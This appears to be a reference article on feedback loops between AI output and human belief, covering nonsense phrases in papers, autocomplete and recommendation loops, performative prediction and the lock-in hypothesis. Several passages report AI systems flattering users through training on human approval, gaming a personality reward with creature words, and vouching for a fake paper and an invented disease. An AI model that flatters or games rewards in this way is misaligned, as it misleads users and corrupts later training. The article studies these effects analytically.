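# Feedback loops between AI output and human belief

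## How AI output and human belief feed each other

A belief loop is the cycle in which AI output changes what people think and write, and their text then trains later AI systems. The most important systems here are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from very large collections of text to predict what comes next in a passage, one word or part of a word at a time. Until about 2022, people wrote nearly all of that text without AI's help, so influence ran almost entirely from people to models. It now runs in both directions. Readers can pick up a model's error and repeat it in text that trains later models. Whether the error grows, fades or persists through this cycle is an open question.

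### A nonsense phrase in scientific papers

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, yet it has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers and in the output of several language models. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced it to two unrelated errors. When two papers from the 1950s were scanned, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably because the name of a real technique, "scanning electron microscopy", was mistranslated. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

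The three researchers then gave a series of language models snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3, built in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not, but the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. The phrase most likely entered the training data through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use. Meanwhile, the phrase became more frequent in new papers.

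According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the publisher Elsevier at first defended the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" because a journal's editor-in-chief considered it a fair shortening of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

The middle step of this story is inferred, since nobody has shown that the phrase in the newer papers came from a chatbot. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested to Retraction Watch that a model had picked up the phrase and that a network of authors then plagiarised the machine-written text. This was speculation, and authors also copy from one another without AI. The later models may have learned the phrase from the same old scans rather than from the new papers.

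### The links of the loop

Suppose a chatbot overstates the benefits of a vitamin whenever someone asks about it. The loop starts with this output. The next stage is exposure. Many people use the same few models, so one mistake can reach a large readership in much the same form. Some readers doubt the answer or forget it, while others come away with a higher opinion of the vitamin, or only with a turn of phrase. This part of the loop, from AI to people, is called uptake, meaning how far people adopt the wording or opinions in AI output.

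People can read a model's answer without adopting it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish asking a model for information from what they call delegation, where a person bases a consequential decision on the model's answer with little checking or comparison. Most of the studies they review record what people intend or report, and few observe what people do with the advice.

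Some people who accepted the claim about the vitamin now write about it in a blog post, a forum reply or a school essay. Others only press the approval button under the chatbot's answer. Automated crawlers then collect public web pages, and companies store the ratings. This collection misses beliefs that nobody writes down or acts on. A developer filters the data, mixes it with other material and trains a new model, whose answer about the vitamin may be a little more favourable than the previous model's. Return, the part of the loop from people to AI, is how far AI-influenced human text and ratings shape later models.

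### How human views reach a model

Training has two main stages, and human views enter at both. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of collected text. The training program shows it a passage, compares its guess at the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual word more likely. This rewards accurate prediction whether or not the passage is true. A model picks up a claim mainly because the text repeats it in similar contexts.

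It is uncertain how often a claim must be repeated before a model learns it. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Aaron Tay, who writes about academic search tools, doubts that models learn citations to nonexistent papers from pretraining, because each one makes up too small a fraction of the text. "Vegetative electron microscopy" was also rare, yet GPT-3 learned it. Both can be true, because Snoswell and his co-authors prompted the models with the passages around the phrase, where almost no other continuation was likely. A model may repeat a rare claim only when a user's wording is close to the text where the claim appeared.

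Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Developers shape the model's behaviour with chosen examples of good answers, with human or AI ratings, or with tasks that a computer can check, such as sums and programs. Opinion enters most easily through ratings. People judge which of several model answers is better, and developers use these judgements, called preference data, to reward the model for answers of the kind people chose. If raters have grown used to a chatbot's tone or politics, they may prefer more of the same. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that people paid to label data may hand the work to an AI model, or may do it themselves under the influence of the models they use. Checkable tasks leave much less room for this, because a program runs or fails whatever the rater believes.

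Human ratings could also push the loop toward agreeable answers. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that human feedback teaches models to meet people's expectations at the expense of objectivity. It also proposes that these answers then become part of later training text, though this second step is conjecture.

The loop can also bypass training, because many chatbots search the web while they answer and can pick up a false claim soon after someone posts it. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes receiving, as a journal editor, a manuscript that cited a nonexistent paper under Williamson's own name. A variant of that invented reference had 43 citations in Google Scholar by the time Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT said the paper was genuine and gave as evidence a web page that cited it. Some of the citing papers are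 dated 2019 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, so human carelessness may have started the error.

In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg posted two fake studies of an invented disease, "bixonimania". Within weeks, Futurism reported, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real. Peer-reviewed articles later cited the fake studies. The studies more likely reached the chatbots through live search than through training, because a few weeks is very little time to train and release a new model.

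### Three kinds of AI-shaped text

AI-shaped text is text that an AI system generated, that someone edited with AI, or that someone wrote unaided after AI had influenced their wording or views.

Text generated by a model spreads the model's claims as well as its wording, unless someone checks the claims. When a model edits a person's text, the claims start with the person, but the model may change them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared edits by language models with human edits of the same text and found that the models' edits changed the meaning and made the language both more emotional and more argumentative. Its authors suspect that training on human approval may be the cause, which would make editing tools another way for human ratings to influence public text.

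Text written without AI is the hardest kind to recognise. Researchers commonly look for marker words such as "delve" and "intricate", which models favour and people once used rarely. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) takes this approach, and its introduction explains that the estimate depends on how common these words would be if language models had never existed, which nobody has been able to observe since November 2022. An astronomer who writes without AI but picked up "delve" from other people's AI-edited papers would also raise the count.

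All three kinds can enter a training set labeled "human", which makes them hidden synthetic data. A filter that looks for machine-written text is unlikely to catch the third kind.

### Loops in data and loops in people

Models can also learn from model output without any change in human belief. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) documents a case. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for nerdiness tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality.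 Some of the models' answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins.

The loop was in the data and didn't require any user to start talking about goblins. OpenAI could act on it by removing the reward and filtering out the creature words, although these changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already begun training. The repair depended on having a word to count, so a slant in how a model discusses taxation would be much harder to find this way.

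When the loop runs through people, their views change before anyone records them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno place this change "one step upstream" of the data and argue that the usual remedies do not reach it. A developer can keep old text, filter out synthetic text or pay people to write something new, so that the corpus contains only human writing, but the writers may still have formed their views with a chatbot's help. If two bloggers ask the same chatbot about the vitamin and each writes up the answer in their own words, a training set will hold what look like two independent reports. The training set lacks provenance, the record of where a claim came from and whether several reports share one source.

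Their argument is stronger for recent subjects than for older ones. Text written before 2022 is independent of chatbots, and there is plenty of it on the boiling point of water or the causes of the First World War, but none on a new drug or last month's election.

### A small model of the loop

A simple model, which is only an illustration and does not come from a published source, shows why uptake and return matter together. Let *a* be uptake and *b* be return, each a number between 0 and 1, and let *d* be the bias that each round of training adds. This bias has a direction. For example, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of invented citations in the scientific literature, found that these citations disproportionately credit male and already prominent scholars.

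People's error is *a* times the error of the model they use. The next model's error is *d* plus *b* times people's error, which makes it *d* plus *ab* times the error of the model before. The product *ab* is the loop gain, the fraction of a bias that survives one full trip round the loop. Each new model therefore carries its own *d*, a share *ab* of its predecessor's, a share (*ab*)² of the one before that, and so on. When *ab* is below 1 the sum settles at

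*d* / (1 − *ab*).

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, the gain is 0.15 and the error settles at about 1.18*d*, so the loop adds less than a fifth to the error that training would have produced anyway. With both at 0.9, the gain is 0.81 and the error settles at about 5.3*d*, though it has reached only about 3*d* by the fourth model in the series. A higher gain also makes a mistake last longer after developers fix its cause. At a gain of 0.15, about 2% of the old error is left after two trips around the loop, while at 0.81 about 12% is left after ten.

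High uptake alone does not make a model's error grow. If people believe nearly all of a model's output but none of it returns to training, *b* is zero and the error stays at *d*, though it still misleads them.

The formula assumes that whatever people do not take from AI, and whatever AI models do not take from AI-influenced people, is accurate and pulls the error towards zero. If these outside sources lean the same way as the AI, the error will be larger than the formula gives. As *ab* approaches 1, the outside pull disappears and the settled error grows without limit, so *ab* = 1 is the threshold that matters for lock-in.

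It also assumes that the truth stays the same whatever people believe, as it does for a microscope or a vitamin. Kolt and colleagues give the contrasting example of algorithms that predict house prices, which change those prices because buyers and sellers act on the predictions. Some claims about people may also change what they describe. *Social Priors* (2026) found that descriptions of AI users could shift how much models trust and cooperate with those users, and raises the possibility that such descriptions become self-fulfilling from one generation of models to the next.

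Published models allow for more complicated behaviour than the formula above. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model the rating route in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, a model offers users several outputs, and users tend to pick the one closest to their tastes. The next model trains on those picks, and users' tastes then move some way towards what it typically produces. If the picks are the only training data, an output that starts with a large enough lead eventually displaces all the others. If developers mix in a large enough share of fixed outside data, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, simulate human cognition, data quality and model capability together, and find that growing reliance on AI can tip the system into low diversity.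 The formula above cannot produce this shift because it treats *a* and *b* as fixed.

### Four views of where the loop leads

One view is that the loop can end in lock-in, where one belief dominates a population and new evidence no longer dislodges it. Another is that the loop will lead to homogenisation, where wording, style or ideas vary less across many writers, without making beliefs any less accurate. A third is that the loop can correct error, because a model more accurate than its readers makes their beliefs more accurate through the same process. The fourth is that new data and outside evidence keep the loop too weak to matter much and also prevent model collapse, in which models trained over several generations on the output of earlier models lose accuracy and variety.

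The disagreement is about how much wording and opinion people absorb from AI, how much text influenced by AI ends up in training data, what models learn from that text, and what happens in the few studies that have tested the whole loop.

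## Search autocomplete and recommendation systems as earlier loops

Loops of this kind existed before chatbots. Autocomplete, for example, offers a short list of ways to finish a query when someone begins typing into a search box. The psychologist Robert Epstein (2023) testified to the US Senate that Google introduced the feature as an option in 2004 and switched it on for everyone in 2008.

A search engine logs the queries that people submit. When a user types a few letters, it finds logged queries that begin with those letters, ranks them largely by how often people have used them, and shows the first few. The user either keeps typing or picks a suggestion, usually one near the top. In both cases the finished query enters the log and counts towards the next ranking. Search engines also tailor the list to the user and withhold some suggestions.

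### How a small lead grows

Suppose people are equally curious about why cats purr and why cats knead, but a search engine's log has 52 searches for purring and 48 for kneading. Each day 100 people type "why do cats". Of these, 70 finish typing the question they had in mind, 35 for each, and the other 30 choose the top autocomplete suggestion, which is purring because it has more searches. Purring therefore gains 65 searches a day and kneading gains 35. After ten days the counts are 702 and 398, so purring has 64% of the searches even though people are equally interested in both questions.

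The split levels off at 65 to 35 because 70 people a day still type what they meant to. If the log had started at 48 and 52, kneading would have ended up ahead by the same margin. People's curiosity about cats hasn't changed, so anyone who used the log to measure it would be badly wrong.

The ranking causes most of the damage because it always puts the leading question on top, even if the lead is slight. If the search engine instead put each question on top in proportion to its share of the log, the early leader's share would shrink to about 50.4% after ten days. The split also depends on how often people accept suggestions. Epstein cites an estimate that people click a suggestion in about 23% of searches, and at that rate the split would level off near 62 to 38.

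### Stereotypes in suggested questions

Some autocomplete suggestions express stereotypes about social groups. In *Why do white people have thin lips?*, Baker and Potts (2013) typed question words and the names of social groups into Google, in combinations such as "why are blacks", and collected the 2,690 questions that it suggested. They then sorted the questions by the qualities mentioned. Baker's own summary, *In the press*, reports that among the 12 groups, male, black and gay people attracted the most negative stereotypes.

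Baker and Potts also described a loop with the same mechanism as the cat example, but they inferred it and did not observe anyone's clicks. They wrote that the questions appear because many people have typed them, and that popular questions probably attract more clicks and so keep appearing (quoted in HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds*).

Baker wrote that the paper does not argue that readers automatically absorb the stereotypes, although young or uncritical users might, and people who already hold them may feel vindicated. *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* (2024) notes that most earlier studies examined the output of general search engines, especially Google. Such studies can show that a stereotype appears among the suggestions without showing how it affects the people who read it.

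### Experiments on undecided voters

Epstein's testimony includes five experiments that measured people's responses, and the first four measured clicks. In one, 1,126 participants chose among search suggestions for the two main candidates for US vice-president in 2016. A suggestion containing the word "scandal" drew 45% of clicks, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and drew more when it was higher on the list. In another, a negative suggestion drew 51% of clicks in a list of two, 39% in a list of four and 23% in a list of eight.

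The fifth experiment measured the voting preferences of 340 Americans who knew little about Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election. Participants read a short biography of each candidate, stated a preference, spent up to 15 minutes using an imitation of Google and then stated a preference again. Before seeing any search results, three of the four groups had to click one of four suggestions about one candidate. A positive suggestion led to results ranked in that candidate's favour, and a negative one to results ranked in the opponent's favour. The fourth group went straight to biased results.

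| What participants saw first | Change in number of supporters |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | +39.6% |
| Four positive suggestions | +48.9% |
| Four negative suggestions | −40.5% |
| Three positive, one negative | −7.5% (not statistically significant) |

The first row shows that biased results swayed people about as much without any suggestions. The experimenters had set up the suggestions to determine which biased results a person saw. Outside the laboratory, a search for a politician's scandals may return both accusations and defences.

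Epstein concludes that manipulated suggestions could in theory turn an even split among undecided voters into more than 90 to 10, but the figures do not support this. By the paper's measure, a rise of 48.9% turns an even split into about 74 to 26. The larger figure comes from adding the shifts of two groups, and no group moved that far. The basic pattern seems repeatable, since Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), in *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, reported similar shifts from an experiment of the same design with 661 participants.

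The experiment also required participants to study the list and click something on it, whereas real suggestions are usually on screen for a fraction of a second. Most voters know more about their own country's candidates than these participants knew about Abbott and Gillard. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election?* criticized Epstein's related work on search rankings for assuming an equally strong effect on every undecided voter, although not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates. The same objection applies to Epstein's estimate that biased suggestions and results together might have shifted between 1.48 million and 2 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016.

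These experiments are evidence about uptake only. The participants' clicks never changed the suggestions that later participants saw.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used search data to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers built it by comparing 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and keeping the terms that matched best. Between August 2011 and September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. By early 2013, they were more than double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from CDC data a few weeks old was more accurate.

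Some of the errors in Google's flu system came from its original design. With so many candidate search terms and so few data points, some terms matched by chance or because they were popular in winter, and the first version missed the out-of-season flu pandemic of 2009. Google also changed its search engine. In June 2011 it began to suggest additional search terms alongside results, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the system's errors. Google had probably prompted some of the searches that its flu system then counted as signs of illness.

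Nobody outside Google could confirm this, because the company never published the 45 search terms the system used. News coverage may also have frightened people into searching during the 2012–13 flu season, though the overestimates had begun more than a year earlier.

Google Flu Trends was only part of a loop, since its estimates did not train the system that offered search suggestions. But it shows how a company can unintentionally alter the behaviour it is measuring, and why outside evidence is valuable. Combining Google's estimates with older CDC data cut the average error to less than half that of Google's estimates alone. The CDC's figures came from reports of doctor visits, which a change to a search page affects far less than it affects searches.

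### Suggestions that a model writes

Classic autocomplete mostly repeats what people have typed, but AI search can suggest questions nobody has asked. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Follow Up Questions With Suggestions* (2025) reported suggestions in the follow-up section of AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search. The same site's *Google AI Mode Follow Up Search Suggestions* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Google was testing another format at the bottom of some answers.

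*From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) describes a system of this kind, in which a language model writes the recommended queries, users click some of them, and developers use the clicks to train the model further. The paper acknowledges that the model's pre-existing knowledge and first training examples shape the recommendations and may lead them away from what users want. Clicks cannot fully correct this, because users can only click on what the model offers. The developers therefore add variety by using a larger model to rewrite the training examples in different styles. They also add some randomness to the live system, so that the same query can bring up different recommendations.

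This means the loop can start from the model's own tendencies, whereas in the cat example the initial lead came from four extra searches by people. The click log will still look like a record of human interest.

### Recommendation systems

Services that recommend films, music or products also learn from choices they have influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied this with a simulation, which let them compare people's choices with their true tastes, something no real platform can do.

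Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes. In every round, ten new items appeared and each user chose one, guided partly by taste and partly by the item's place in a ranked list. The second item on the list got 57% of the weight of the first, and the tenth got 16%. The researchers compared four common recommendation methods with two benchmarks, a random list and an ideal list based on each user's true tastes. They ran one version in which they trained each method once and another in which they retrained it every round on all the choices so far.

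The similarity between two users was measured as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen, and was compared with what the ideal list would have produced. After a single training, similar users became slightly more alike than they would have been with the ideal list, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining it kept growing under all four common methods, with no corresponding benefit to users. Recommending the most popular items made the whole community most alike. Users whose choices had converged most with those of their nearest neighbour also tended to benefit least from the items they chose.

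This simulation shows that people can look increasingly alike in a platform's data while their tastes differ as much as ever. Because it held those tastes fixed, it cannot show that recommendations change what people want or believe.

Field evidence on echo chambers, in which people mostly encounter views they already hold, is mixed. Kolt and colleagues say recommendation systems reinforce users' existing preferences. Chaney and colleagues review earlier work and leave open whether these systems mainly promote what is already popular or lead people to niche items. Some researchers have looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes what a system recommends, but Chaney and colleagues doubt that the results generalise. They also suggest that niche echo chambers and the dominance of majority taste may both arise when a system relies too heavily on what it has already learned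 about its users.

### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory that covers all these cases. It calls a prediction performative when the prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Its example is a bank that expects an applicant to default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon have to return and keeps them from returning by giving them extra care.

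*Performative Prediction* includes the example of a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the prediction. In a simplified version, the chance is 70% when the prediction is 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the chance by 0.2 points. A model that predicts 70% therefore raises the chance to 74%. After retraining on the new results, it predicts 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and with further retraining the process settles at 75%. This follows the loop formula *d* / (1 − *ab*), where *d* is 20 points and the loop gain *ab* is 0.2, giving a final value 25 points above 50%.

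Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable. The model is the best fit to the data it helps to produce, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Stability is a weak guarantee. The prediction of 75% is exactly right, but 5 of those percentage points result from the model's own influence. A model that took this influence into account when minimising its squared error would predict 83%. This would overstate the true chance, which would rise only to about 77%, but the error would still be slightly smaller because an outcome is easier to predict when its probability is further from 50%.

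The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining must settle:

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

Here *ε* is the sensitivity of the data, or how far they can shift when the model changes by a given amount. *γ* measures how much better the best model fits the data than its neighbours do, and *β* measures how sharply the direction of training can change when the data or the model changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which plays the same role as loop gain. If this factor is below 1, as the condition requires, the models converge to the same stable point wherever they started.

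If the data react too abruptly, retraining may never settle. Suppose that the outcome is 0 whenever a model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The same would happen with a traffic forecast that everyone followed, because drivers would avoid whichever road was predicted to be jammed and leave it empty. The top of a suggestion list also reacts abruptly, since one extra search can swap the order of two questions and redirect 30 people a day. As a result, searches in the cat example can settle at 65 to 35 in favor of either question, depending on chance.

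Later work has relaxed the conditions for stability. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that retraining settles for a broader class of problems if developers also use data from earlier rounds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that, however the data react, many methods that learn continually reach a looser kind of stability, in which a random mixture of the models is stable even if no single one is. Their method may require deploying a very large number of models, which is easier for a search ranking than for a large language model.

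### Remedies

Search companies have mostly tried removing bad suggestions. In May 2013 a German court told Google to make sure that its suggestions were not offensive or defamatory, according to CASS's *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’*. In 2016 Google said that it would not show offensive or disparaging predictions next to a person's name, though Epstein found exceptions, including "trumpisanidiot" in July 2020. Baker proposed letting users flag suggestions and removing those that drew enough complaints. Flags exist now, but the users interviewed for Information Matters' *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) all agreed that the flags are hard to find. These users also wanted to see the sources behind each suggestion.

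Removing a suggestion breaks the loop for one phrase at a time and can bias the list in a new way. In August 2016, typing "hillary clinton is" brought up eight suggestions on Bing, seven of them negative, and two on Google, "winning" and "awesome". Google denied favouring any candidate. Negative suggestions attract many clicks, so removing them for one politician but not another would change what people read about each.

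Another option is to warn people about the bias. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, found that biased search rankings shifted voting preferences by 39.0% without a warning, 22.1% with an alert about the bias, and 13.8% with a more detailed alert. Warnings may not work as well everywhere. Scientific American reported that they made no difference in a study of biased suggestions shown to people as they wrote.

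Randomizing the order of suggestions corrects the data rather than the user's behavior. If the search engine put each of the two questions about cats on top for half of the users, the counts after ten days would be 552 and 548. However, some people would see a less useful list. *From Prompting to Alignment* uses randomness to collect clicks on a wider range of suggestions.

A search engine can also correct the log without changing the display. If it records which queries people typed in full and which they picked from the list, it can rank the questions using only the typed queries, which gives cat counts of 402 and 398. A less drastic method keeps the picks but gives less weight to those from positions that attract clicks regardless of what they show. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make the users' choices in their simulation less alike and serve their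 tastes better. They recommend that platforms at least record what the system was recommending when users made each choice.

### What carries over to language models

Like autocomplete, a language model learns from how often things appear in a record that its output has helped shape, and the record does not separate what people would have written anyway from what they picked up from the system. Kolt and colleagues describe feedback loops in both recommendation systems and language models, and warn that errors could compound from one generation of language models to the next.

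The best remedies carry over poorly to chatbots. A suggestion list offers a few fixed options, and the company that displays it also keeps the log, so it can know what each user saw, in what position, and what the user did next. A chatbot writes a paragraph, and a reader may reword one claim from it on another company's website a month later. The developer then has no exposure record to use in reweighting that text.

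The evidence from search also concerns a weaker kind of influence than a chatbot's. Someone who clicks on the suggestion "why do cats knead" has only asked a question, whereas a chatbot's answer makes claims. Search logs are therefore better evidence of what people pay attention to than of what they believe.

The theorem assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whenever a developer deploys it. But people remember what earlier models told them, so the text they write depends on those models as well as the current one. The theorem also requires training to have a single, sharply defined best answer, which large neural networks generally lack. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge when a condition of this kind fails. It may still converge in practice.

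Preference data are the closest counterpart to a click log. The developer chooses which answers to show a rater, can shuffle their order and record which one the rater picked, so random display and correction for position both work. Neither method can remove preferences that raters have already acquired from chatbots.

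## The view that the loop locks in false beliefs

Developers who train a model on people's text and ratings generally treat these as independent evidence, even if the people took their views from an earlier model. Users make a similar mistake when they treat a chatbot as an outside expert, although it learned from people like them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the two mistakes together can leave a whole population confident of something false, as people once were that the sun went round the Earth. Where a question has no factual answer, they think the same process could entrench harmful beliefs, such as those that supported slavery. They support their argument with a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations with ChatGPT.

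### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that 100 people each have 10 units of evidence about whether a vitamin prevents colds, or 1,000 units in all. They share one AI adviser, whose only evidence comes from them. The adviser counts only a fifth of what each person claims, which is 2 units per person and 200 in total. Each person likewise counts only a fifth of the adviser's 200 units, which is 40, and adds them to their own 10 to get 50.

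So far the adviser has helped, because everyone benefits from evidence that the others gathered. The trouble starts in the next round, when each person reports 50 units, 40 of which came from the adviser, and the adviser treats them all as new. Its total rises to 1,000 and each person's to 210. Two rounds later each person claims 3,410 units, more than three times all the evidence that exists, although nobody has gathered any new evidence since the start.

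People's belief about the vitamin is still a fair average of what they knew at the beginning. But if someone now runs a trial worth another 10 units and finds that the vitamin doesn't work, the result will hardly change a belief that seems to rest on 3,410 units. At the start, the same trial would have counted for as much as everything the person running it knew.

Economists call the users' part of this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as treating agreement between two sources as independent corroboration, and shows that it is harmless when the sources share no evidence. The harm grows as the sources share more evidence, and a belief loop keeps increasing the amount they share.

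### The threshold for lock-in

The formal model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, all estimating the same unknown number, such as the size of the vitamin's effect. At every step, each agent takes a measurement with some random error. The agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements so far. The precision of this belief (one divided by the variance) grows in proportion to the number of measurements.

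Each agent also has an aggregate belief, which combines the private belief with what the agent hears from others. Agents tell each other only their aggregate beliefs. A listener therefore can't tell how much of a claim the speaker measured and how much the speaker heard from someone else, possibly from the listener. At each step an agent averages its private belief with the aggregate beliefs it hears, giving more weight to those with higher precision, and adds up the precisions:

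*q*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ₊₁ + *W q*ₜ

Here *p* lists the agents' private precisions, *q* lists their aggregate precisions, and *W* is the trust matrix, a table of how much each agent trusts each other agent. An entry of 0 means that the agent ignores the other's belief. At 0.1 it counts a tenth of the precision the other claims, at 1 it accepts the claim in full, and above 1 it trusts the other more than itself. For one AI adviser with three users, the matrix looks like this:

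| Trust placed by | in the adviser | in user A | in user B | in user C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User A | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User B | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User C | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number λ₁ is how strongly the AI learns from each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. Users never talk to one another. With *N* − 1 users, a round trip through the adviser multiplies claimed precision by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, because the adviser adds up the claims of all its users. Qiu and colleagues prove that what happens in the long run depends on whether this product exceeds 1. The threshold is

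(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Every agent's aggregate belief converges on the truth with probability 1 at or below the threshold. Above it, every agent has zero probability of reaching the truth, even though they all keep taking accurate measurements forever.

The threshold can be low. With one adviser and 100 users (*N* = 101), the system reaches it when both trust levels are 0.1, meaning that each side disregards nine tenths of the precision the other claims. Any further trust produces lock-in. In numerical tests with 15 runs per setting, beliefs converged on the truth when the product was 0.9. At 1.0 they still moved towards the truth but became overconfident, and at 1.1 every run ended on a false value.

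The product resembles loop gain, but it tracks claimed certainty instead of bias. Unlike loop gain, it can exceed 1, because a hundred small claims add up to a large one.

The printed theorem mistakenly uses the symbol for the private mean instead of the one for the aggregate belief. The proof in the appendix defines the error with the aggregate belief, and the result holds for that. It doesn't hold for the private mean, because an average of independent, unbiased measurements always approaches the truth, whatever anyone else believes. So a person in this model could escape lock-in at any time by ignoring the adviser and relying on their own measurements.

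### Why early evidence wins

A version with a single variable, which is an illustration and not part of the paper, makes the mechanism easier to follow. Imagine one agent that hears only an echo of its own last aggregate belief, and trusts the echo to the degree *ρ*. At each step it adds its full private record to *ρ* times the previous aggregate, which already contained nearly all of that record. By step *t*, an observation from step *s* carries the weight

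(*ρ*^(*t*−*s*+1) − 1) / (*ρ* − 1)

and the newest observation always has a weight of 1. In the model with an adviser, *ρ* corresponds to the square root of (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, since a round trip takes two steps.

If *ρ* is 0.9, the first observation weighs about 10 times as much as the newest at step 50. Each observation's weight eventually levels off at 10 times that of the newest, so old observations end up counting equally and their average approaches the truth. If *ρ* is 1.1, the first observation weighs about 1,164 times as much as the newest at step 50, and the ratio keeps growing. In the long run, the first ten observations keep about 61% of the total weight, and all those after the fiftieth together get less than 1%.

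The locked-in belief is false, but it needn't be far from the truth. With *ρ* at 1.1, it ends up about as accurate as an average of 21 observations, no matter how many the agent makes. If a single observation is typically off by 10 points, the belief will typically be off by about 2. The agent's overconfidence is a much larger error. After 50 observations, the agent is as confident as about 12,300 observations would justify.

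A larger error requires measurements that are biased in one direction, and the theorem assumes there are none. The first reports on a new drug often come from people with a stake in it, and a loop above the threshold would preserve their bias along with the random error.

### A simulation with language models

The theorem concerns numbers, but people mostly hold and exchange beliefs in words, so Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation in which 100 agents held short written opinions. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-Nano played each agent. The topics were four posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. One was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, betrayed her ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The others concerned population decline, the Supreme Court's campaign-finance ruling in *Citizens United*, and whether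 public discourse had become stupider since Donald Trump's first election.

In every round, each agent consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, that had read opinions from the group. The agent then restated its own view in fewer than ten words. A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed each statement on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions on the topic.

Opinions converged on an extreme, near 0.1 or 0.9, in all four cases. On Ginsburg, the agents started in two opposed camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The result held across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

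The simulation is weaker evidence than the theorem because its agents received no new evidence. In the theorem, new measurements keep arriving, but double counting overwhelms them. In the simulation, agents could learn only what other agents already thought, so the simulation couldn't show whether evidence would have changed the final belief. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and want future simulations to give agents new evidence alongside the authority's view.

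The instructions also pushed agents towards agreement on an extreme. They told agents that the authority had expertise, forbade them to call the question complex, and required an unambiguous stance. The authority had to pick a single belief, whereas a chatbot that described how opinion was divided would have kept exposing agents to minority views. Some agents still moved to hedged positions.

In an earlier version, 100 simulated users asked a tutor questions and edited a shared list of statements, which the program cut to the 100 highest-ranked after each round. Two of the three runs ended with the whole list on one topic, research integrity in one and the thalamus (a part of the brain) in the other. When the researchers removed the limit on the list, the lock-in disappeared. They concluded that the limit was the main cause and left this version out of their main argument.

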